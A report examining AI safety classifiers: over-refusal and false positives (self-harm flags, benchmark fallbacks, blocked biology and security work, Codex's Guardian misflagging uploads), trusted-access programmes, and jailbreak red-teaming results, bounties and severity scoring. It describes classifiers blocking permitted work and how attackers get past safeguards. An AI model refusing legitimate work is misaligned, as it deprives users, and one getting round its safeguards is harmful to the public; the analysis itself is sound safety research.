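OpenAI's moderation tool is up to 99.8% accurate on self-harm content, according to company documentation that the Raines quote. If one message in 1,000 showed real risk, and the classifier were right 99.8% of the time about both risky and harmless messages, two thirds of its flags would still be wrong. It would wrongly flag people such as a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, a nurse preparing for an exam or a widow describing her husband's death.

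A developer can set a low classifier threshold for showing a crisis line, a higher one for alerting a relative and the highest for contacting emergency services, because a milder response justifies a lower threshold. If the only response is a hard stop, the developer has to choose one threshold for all users.

Broad caution also affects users who are not at risk. In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said the company now had tools that would let it safely relax the restrictions in most cases. The Raines dispute both that ChatGPT was ever restrictive and that OpenAI had reduced the danger.

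A classifier could make fewer errors of both kinds by considering more than one message. A remark about being tired of everything is weak evidence of risk on its own, but much stronger evidence after weeks of rising flags. When the Raines sued, OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT behave reliably across several conversations. A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported safer responses in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context instead of an explicit request. The overview gives no figures for this, doesn't mention self-harm, and doesn't specify whether the context includes earlier conversations.

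### Stricter rules for users under 18

OpenAI also reports that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently to users under 18, but again gives no figures. Such limits work only if the system has a record of the user's age or correctly infers that they are under 18. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age. They criticise the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after the suit because parents have to find them and switch them on.

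Altman tied stricter age checks to looser rules for adults, under the principle "treat adult users like adults". This makes age errors more serious, because a 16-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the looser rules, and an adult misclassified as a teenager loses access to legitimate material.

Age rules also don't protect adults in crisis. Axios mentions Laura Reiley, who wrote about her 29-year-old daughter's suicide and the role a ChatGPT therapy prompt played in it. Reiley asked whether chatbots should have to report conversations about self-harm, a duty that would apply to users of any age.

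### What companion-chatbot laws require

The California Legislature addressed conversations about suicide and self-harm in *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general chatbot that remembers its users and talks about their feelings could plausibly fall within the definition.

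SB 243 bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details. These duties cover users of every age. For users they know to be minors, operators must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The law doesn't require operators to check users' ages, so these additional duties don't apply when an operator doesn't know that a user is a minor.

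From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A rise could mean more users in distress, better detection or more false positives, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone. Operators must also report any protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

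California's SB 243 doesn't require operators to end conversations. Its closest provision concerns prohibiting responses, but that provision only imposes a reporting duty, and a chatbot can withhold one response and keep talking. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for identifying suicidal thoughts and regular notices that the companion isn't human, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The firm's summary doesn't mention a duty to end conversations either. If the Raines win the injunction they want, OpenAI will have to end conversations that SB 243 allows it to continue.

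## What false positives cost users, and access for verified professionals

Outside conversations about self-harm, users who are wrongly blocked by a classifier mostly lose time or get a worse answer. The best measurements of that loss come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with checkable results. Testers can score the weaker model's work to measure the loss, but ordinary users never see the answer they would have had without the block.

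### Benchmark scores with and without fallback

Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but test tasks triggered its classifiers more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model for about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents.

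Another testing firm, Vals AI, scored blocked tasks in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When Vals AI counted those questions as failures, Fable 5 fell to 94th place with 55.56%.

The 93.18% score measures the service with fallback to Opus, as in Anthropic's apps, and the 55.56% score measures the API without fallback, so neither isolates Fable 5's own ability. The 37.6-point difference is the share of test questions that Opus answered correctly after a block, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share.

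Suppose a classifier blocks a share $b$ of someone's tasks. On those tasks, the stronger model would succeed with probability $s$ and the fallback model with probability $w$. The share of tasks that the user loses is

$$b\,s \ \text{ with a refusal}, \qquad b\,(s-w) \ \text{ with a fallback}$$

On GPQA Diamond, $w$ was so high that fallback removed almost all of the loss. Outside testers couldn't measure $s$ because they had no access to Mythos 5, the only model that would attempt the blocked tasks.

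The two models differ more on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over, a drop of nearly a quarter. The switch is the most likely cause, because the interrupted tasks weren't harder for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 23.8% on the uninterrupted tasks and 24.0% on the whole set. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, though. If Opus had taken over on 35% of the tasks, the combined score would be about 21.0%, but the testers reported 22.0%.

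Anthropic can run the comparison that outsiders can't, because it has the same model with looser safeguards. In September 2026, it published results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks that a model does by typing commands. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is roughly twice the standard error of the difference, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

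The two versions share their weights, so the safeguards are the obvious explanation. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Opus models completed most of the test tasks on which the safeguards intervened, which probably lowered Fable 5.1's scores.

Frequent blocks don't always lower benchmark scores much. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency that reviewed the Fable 5 system card, reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 trailed Mythos 5 only slightly on most coding tests. On a related set of scientific tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. Anthropic attributes that gap to safeguards, but it is far smaller than the standard error of about 4 points the company reported for the same test in September.

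### Who gets blocked

Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when the firm counted refusals as failures, even though the model refused nearly all of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions. The index averages many kinds of work, so it can hide a large effect on a specialist who does only one of them.

The 5% of sessions figure has the same weakness, because blocks cluster among a few users. Biologists were the clearest example at launch. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery while its safeguards sent questions about biological and chemical research to an older model.

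Anthropic's August retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85% but left dual-use research blocked. Most of the earlier fallbacks must therefore have been triggered by questions that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer, such as what a lab result means. The change helped patients, students and clinicians. But Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, so a scientist designing a drug would have noticed little improvement.

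Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for security work. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding agent. The same announcement also describes the drop as 60% fewer false positives, but not every intervention is a false positive. Part of the drop came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, and many of the blocks under the old rule were deliberate.

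The new rule greatly helped companies that check their own source code, but not penetration testers, whose work still goes to Opus. Requests to write exploits or search compiled programs for flaws also still go there. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for Firefox's code in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8.

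Fable 5.1 also blocks more purely defensive coding than Opus 5 does, though less than Fable 5 did. A security team that upgrades from Opus 5 could therefore get a more capable model that interrupts the team's work more often.

### Wrongly flagged developers in Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it began using classifiers to detect signs of hacking in Codex traffic and reroute high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker hacking skills.

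OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, warned that the classifiers might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, but predicted they would affect only a very small portion of traffic. Rerouted users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. At first, only the newest test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice of the switch, so some people may briefly have had weaker answers without knowing why. OpenAI promised to add notices elsewhere within days. The guide disclosed the rerouting, so the missing notices seem to have been due to unfinished software, unlike Anthropic's hidden safeguard.

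Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* counted at least ten substantial complaints about false positives on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July 2026. The affected users were doing work such as maintaining their own code, administering servers and defending networks. One user reported that false flags had also blocked the identity check meant to fix the problem.

The ten complaints show that the errors recurred across different kinds of work, but not how common they were, because the tracker leaves out people who had no trouble or didn't report it. Vaughan also argues that the classifier reacts to ordinary programming words such as "token" and "payload", and that it becomes more likely to flag requests as a session goes on. This is an outsider's guess, though it fits the complaints.

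In July, a different safeguard, Guardian, made Codex worse for a few days. Guardian is an AI reviewer that checks the coding agent's actions against written instructions. Vaughan reports that after OpenAI changed those instructions on 9 July, Guardian treated routine uploads of code to users' own private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July. Because written instructions are quick to change, a bad edit can reach every user at once, but the developer can undo it within days.

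OpenAI said in February that it planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. It now checks individual messages for its later models but still restricts whole accounts after repeated flags.

### Delay, stored data and lost trust

In its notices to users, OpenAI says that safety checks delay some answers, but it doesn't give a typical delay. The checks also use computing power. OpenAI says monitoring Astra for unauthorised actions has a "significant compute cost", but customers can't tell from the price how much of it they pay.

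The drawbacks of data retention are better documented, and they affect even customers whom classifiers never block. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode existing contracts under which the company stored nothing, and that customers could not opt out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because its private questions would have stayed on Anthropic's servers.

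Anthropic promised to log all human access to the stored data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it. It also said the data would help it find and reduce false positives. Customers were giving up some privacy partly in exchange for fewer wrong blocks later.

Forrester went further and linked the 30-day window to the possibility of the government seeing customers' conversations. The evidence for this is weak, because the executive order Forrester cites is about companies voluntarily sharing new models with the government before release, not sharing conversations.

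In response to customers' objections, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, a system it developed with more than 100 customers. It stores conversations in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data.

Lost trust is harder to measure. After the hidden safeguard was revealed, some researchers said they could no longer rely on Fable 5 in their own field, but their statements don't show how many people stopped using it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained about the retention rule and the "sometimes comically" broad biology blocks, but still called Fable 5 "very obviously" the best model.

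The claim that blocked customers move to less guarded models is plausible but mostly unsupported so far. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, so a customer whose work kept triggering the classifiers had a comparable alternative. Forrester predicted that security teams would instead share prompts that get around the fallback. To find out which response is more common, researchers would need usage figures by profession from before and after a classifier's launch, which probably only the developers have.

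### How OpenAI verifies security professionals

Trusted access is the developers' main answer for professionals whose legitimate work resembles misuse. OpenAI started a pilot for cybersecurity in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. At the end of November, according to OpenAI, the process worked like this:

1. An individual aged 18 or over, a company or a government applies. A company's administrator has to approve and submit its application.
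2. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended work and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It may ask about an organisation's security capabilities. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.
3. If OpenAI approves the application, it grants one of two tiers, Blue or Red. The looser safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects.
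4. The user turns them on for a request, for example with a switch in the Codex app.

Users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. OpenAI makes users responsible for following these rules, so the process confirms a penetration tester's identity but not that the owner of each target system has agreed to the test.

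The tier determines which models become less restrictive:

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
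| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Some safeguards remain even with Red. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the pilot, the programme would still forbid stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. Daybreak's terms also forbid dual-use work done with malicious intent.

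OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Without special access, a researcher can expect the safeguards to block help with work such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. OpenAI offers access only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls. It still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help for everyone, including institutions with access.

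### What Daybreak Blue changed

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it tested how much security work the model completed with and without Blue. A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows that a vulnerability is real, and red-teaming means simulating an attack to test defences.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with Blue | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
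| Authorised red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cybersecurity requests in a separate OpenAI test, though many of those requests were presumably outside Blue's intended scope.

These figures are the best evidence that trusted access can let professionals do work that deliberate dual-use blocks would otherwise prevent. Without approval, a professional would get only about one red-team task in 14 done. Completion depends on the model's ability as well as its safeguards, so the 23.1% of red-team tasks that Astra didn't finish with Blue weren't necessarily blocked. The tests also can't measure how often approved users misuse their access.

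By the end of November, the Astra figures had become misleading for many Blue users. Under the newer rules, Blue loosens Astra's safeguards only in organisations that also have Red approval, and individuals can't apply for Red. An independent tester who reads about the 92% and gets approved for Blue would still face Astra's standard safeguards, and would get fewer refusals only from other models, such as GPT-6 Sol.

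### Anthropic's programmes

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. In June, it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that these included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access.

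Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. That is a substantial benefit, but without a comparison it's unclear how many a more restricted model would have found. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Anthropic has since started taking applications for two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program first gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, and by December they could also apply for Mythos 5.2. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, loosens the biology safeguards for professional research and development. All other safeguards stay in place, so a verified biologist still can't use Mythos to write exploits.

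A vetted professional who gets Opus with looser safeguards, but not Mythos, may not lose much. In Anthropic's December results, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on designing proteins that bind to a target, against 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. The gap was wider on a cybersecurity test, where Opus scored 67.6% and Mythos scored 76.3%.

Anthropic also offers narrower forms of access. It told applicants for its rare disease grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Any customer on its Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan the customer's code and suggest fixes. The product gives customers the results of this defensive work without letting them use Mythos for anything else. This suits companies that want to secure their code, but not researchers who need the model for other work.

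### Exclusion, stolen accounts and gatekeepers

Trusted access does little for people whom a classifier flags by mistake; they need a better classifier. A developer whose routine upload looks like data theft has no special profession to prove, and shouldn't need an identity check to save their work. OpenAI said in February that it wanted very few users to need its trusted access programme and that joining might not suit everyone.

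Among people who need dual-use help, independent researchers are the most clearly disadvantaged. They can't apply for Daybreak Red or join OpenAI's biology programme without an institution. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was focusing Glasswing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. These rules exclude people who find flaws in open-source software in their spare time, though they make sense if the aim is to protect the most people with the fewest approvals. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source projects. Credits make the model cheaper to use but don't by themselves loosen its safeguards.

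Access also depends on location. Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries by June, but when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add others in the US and abroad. Until it does, a hospital outside the US may face attackers who use other models while its security staff wait for permission from Anthropic and the US government.

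Approving more people increases the risk of account theft, because every approved account is worth stealing. With Blue, Astra's completion rate on exploit tasks rose from 2.4% to 92%, and someone who stole an approved account could get the same increase. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 people had such accounts and one in 1,000 lost control of theirs each year, ten intruders a year would get the looser safeguards. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

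OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Blue. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. Monitoring continues after approval, which should help catch someone using a stolen account if their requests differ from the owner's usual work. It would help less against an approved employee who misuses their access, since their requests might look much like the approved work.

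Finally, trusted access gives developers power over other people's professions. Forrester criticised Anthropic for setting the scope and sensitivity of Fable 5's safeguards "without any real public governance structure", and deciding who may bypass them raises the same concern. OpenAI's criteria include how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity as a whole, which gives the company wide discretion. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells Claude Security while deciding which other security companies can use Mythos. It has said that it is helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their own products, which makes favouritism less likely. Outsiders could check for favouritism if developers published figures on applications, rejections and waiting times.

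## How well released classifiers resist deliberate misuse

Safety classifiers inconvenience legitimate users when they block them, but in return they should reduce the help that people who mean harm get. Whether they do depends on how well they work against someone who expects to be blocked and keeps trying. Developers test this by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to attack the system and report what gets through.

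### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but reaches only content inside the safety margin, which is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous help, so an attacker who has one can continue a project without having to find more jailbreaks. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic rated every Fable 5 jailbreak it knew of as minor, including the one from Amazon's researchers.

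A narrow jailbreak is less useful to a novice making a biological weapon than to a hacker, because the novice needs help at many stages while the hacker may need only one working exploit. For Astra, OpenAI prioritizes widely reusable attacks but also tracks narrow failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic's best-known results from 2025 come from different versions of its classifiers, and it is easy to credit one version with another's record.

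The prototype withstood 183 attackers for two months. Anthropic had offered them up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and refusing so much makes jailbreaks much easier to block.

The later version of the classifiers refused far less, and in automated testing it cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. But the test used a fixed list of prompts, so it didn't measure resistance to a person who learns from a refusal and tries something else.

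In February 2025, participants in a public contest tried to break a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. No one got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The 339 participants who passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours on the contest, compared with more than 3,000 hours spent on the prototype. The prototype may have resisted attack partly because it refused so much, although the two contests also differed in their questions and rules.

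The public contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept trying and retrained the classifiers.

### The successor and the limits of a bounty

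For its January 2026 paper, Anthropic paid testers to attack four designs in turn. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A flaw counted as high-risk if one attack got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get that much detail on all eight.

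| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design, and the one high-risk flaw they found took 30 hours. One flaw is too little evidence to rank the designs. If the last design had been as weak as the first, testers would have found 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance.

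The cascade's test results are the best guide to how far to trust a report that no universal jailbreak was found. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the cascade without finding one, but expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty tests a system only against the people who take part, and they may not include the most capable attackers.

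Even when a jailbreak succeeds, the model often performs worse under it. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the GPQA Diamond science questions under two attacks of a kind that had beaten the first classifier design. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. Blind guessing on this four-option test would score 25%. An attacker who gets past the classifier with a model this weakened gains rather little. But the gap between the two scores worried Anthropic, because it suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

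### Fable 5

Anthropic ran an external bounty on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers that lasted more than 1,000 hours. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak. Outside red-teaming organisations also found no universal jailbreak for long hacking tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

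The AISI's partial result should count for more than the hours spent on the bounty. According to *State of Jailbreaks* by Davies (2025), who works at the AISI, its testers had broken every system they tried by late 2025. They got part of the way in a short window, so they might well have succeeded with more time. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and its system card describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

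Anthropic also tested its models against an automated attacker that had 400 turns per task and could rewind whenever a classifier blocked it. SC Media reports that the attacker's success rate was 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Because the attacker could adapt, this is the most direct evidence of how much Fable 5's stricter safeguards help. The tasks were mostly simple, though, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote computer. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks.

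An outside partner tested cruder attacks by sending Fable 5 single messages that asked for help with cyberattacks. Some messages used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't show a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. The distinction is real, because a screenshot can show that the system answered but not whether the answer would help an attacker more than a search engine would. However, outsiders had no agreed way to check whether an answer gave meaningful help.

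In September, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This claim is narrower than the one it made for Fable 5, because a jailbreak can be serious without reaching the top of Anthropic's scale.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI let its internal testers read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which no customer can see, so they could work out why an attack had failed and adjust it. Excluding the attacking models, one part of the automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, equivalent to running a single chip for 23 years.

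Old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and kept testing, but gives no figures for how many new jailbreaks were found or how well the mitigations worked.

Four private firms also attacked Astra before its release. They had grey-box access, so they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt but not everything inside the safeguards. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability remained. The firms may therefore have drawn out some forbidden answers without meeting the criteria.

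OpenAI's own team succeeded where the firms didn't, and its deeper access is a likely reason. The firms had worked with OpenAI across several launches and could see more than an ordinary customer, so their failure is fairly good evidence that outside attackers would also fail. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who learns how the safeguards work, for instance from an insider.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

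Software companies have a common scale for rating security flaws, but AI developers have none for jailbreaks. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
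- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores places the jailbreak at one of five levels: none, low, medium, high or critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, however broad or easy it is.

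Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, because a narrow and unreliable technique happened to reveal a critical flaw in widely used software. This rule stops a developer from explaining away an embarrassing level, but the developer can still score the axes generously, so it would help if someone else did the scoring.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very widely used logging component. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the capability gain and the jailbreak's severity level would both be zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

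That seems right for measuring what an attacker gains from one particular jailbreak. It also means that a developer's score can improve without the developer doing anything. Each time a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers get better tools, so a jailbreak of any other developer's model looks less severe. The score for a single jailbreak doesn't reflect the increase in total danger.

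### An independent comparison

Most of these results come from the companies whose products were attacked. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on several companies' models in June and July 2026, using ordinary API access. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 attacks at random from mostly public techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or hacking.

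| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The zeros are impressive compared with the other rows, but they don't rule out a large number of successful attacks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to about 0.3% of all such attacks could still work, at 95% confidence. The toolkit can assemble more than 100 million attacks, so these could include as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The automated graders also missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that human reviewers had identified. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, which is too low to count.

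The bigger limitation is that Timm and colleagues, because of the expense, left out attacks that learn from the model's replies. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The $14,000 is therefore probably the least an attacker would spend using this one method, and someone with a better method might spend less. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

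Judging a classifier by how it handles plain requests can be misleading, because a filter that stops people who ask openly won't necessarily stop people who disguise the question. In the same week that FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, SecureBio found that the model refused dangerous biology questions far more often than in May, apparently because Google had added a filter. FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks easily, though some or all of them may have been in fields that the filter doesn't cover.

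Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. Opus 4.8 blocks much less than Fable 5 did at launch, so blocking nearly all of biology isn't necessary to withstand well-known attacks. Fable 5's extra strictness is therefore justified only if it helps against attackers who adapt, and the main evidence on that is Anthropic's own automated test.

### Whether delay and cost protect anyone

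One objection to classifiers is that they stop legitimate users, such as nurses and penetration testers, who give up after one blocked request, but not determined attackers, who keep trying until something works. Independent testing supports the claim about attackers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system the AISI tested could be bypassed in some way. A cost of $14,000 wouldn't deter a criminal gang either. Anthropic paid $20,000 for the universal jailbreak in its 2025 contest.

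Anthropic replies that it aims to make jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale, which doesn't require preventing every one.

Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Davies says that for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He also found that more capable models were barely more resistant, which suggests that the improvement came from work on safeguards rather than from greater capability.

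Delaying an attacker by seven hours would not by itself do much to justify blocking honest users. Anthropic's stronger argument is that finding a jailbreak takes many failed attempts, which make the attacker easier to detect. In its January 2026 paper, testers needed about 53,000 attempts for each high-risk flaw in the oldest design. If a real attacker needed 50,000, the classifier blocked half of them, and the developer banned any account after 100 blocks, the attacker would lose 250 accounts and leave a long trail for investigators. Few honest users would be blocked nearly that often, so repeated blocks distinguish attackers from honest users much better than any single request does. Bounty participants can usually fail thousands of times without losing access, so their results probably understate how hard a real search would be.

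The alerts stop once someone finds a technique that works. That person can pass it to others, who may get what they want on the first try without triggering the classifier. The developer then has to recognise the technique from its results or hear about it from someone. Anthropic stores conversations for 30 days, which helps with recognition because investigators who learn of a technique can look back for other people using it. Anthropic also said in June that it was creating a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, though criminals are unlikely to report the techniques they use.

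The argument therefore depends on how quickly developers notice jailbreaks, and there is little independent evidence on this. AISI and FAR.AI measured how hard it is to get past the safeguards, but not how long a company takes to detect and block someone who does. For each serious jailbreak, companies could publish when someone first used it, when they found out and whether their own monitoring detected it.

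Classifiers are more likely to stop people who aren't determined. Someone with a violent idea and little skill with chatbots won't spend 30 hours on a jailbreak or buy 250 accounts, and a block may be enough to end the attempt. But this person can try another company's model. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on Grok 4.5 at an estimated cost of $24. If someone is willing to switch, Fable 5's classifiers block only the help that Grok can't give.

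## Whether to release now, wait, or release without a classifier

A developer that has finished a capable model but not a precise classifier for it has four main options, each of which depends on different assumptions.

| Option | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release with a broad classifier and narrow it later | The broad classifier already stops nearly all serious misuse, and what it leaves open is valuable | Claude Fable 5 |
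| Delay until the classifier is better | Early release would do more harm than good, and the extra time will fix the problem | GPT-6 Astra, for several weeks |
| Release only to vetted partners | The developer can tell whom to trust, and the partners can keep their access secure | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Release without a blocking classifier | The model adds little to what attackers can already get | Claude Opus 4.6, for hacking |

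Developers often combine these options. Anthropic released Fable 5 with broad classifiers to everyone on the same day it gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

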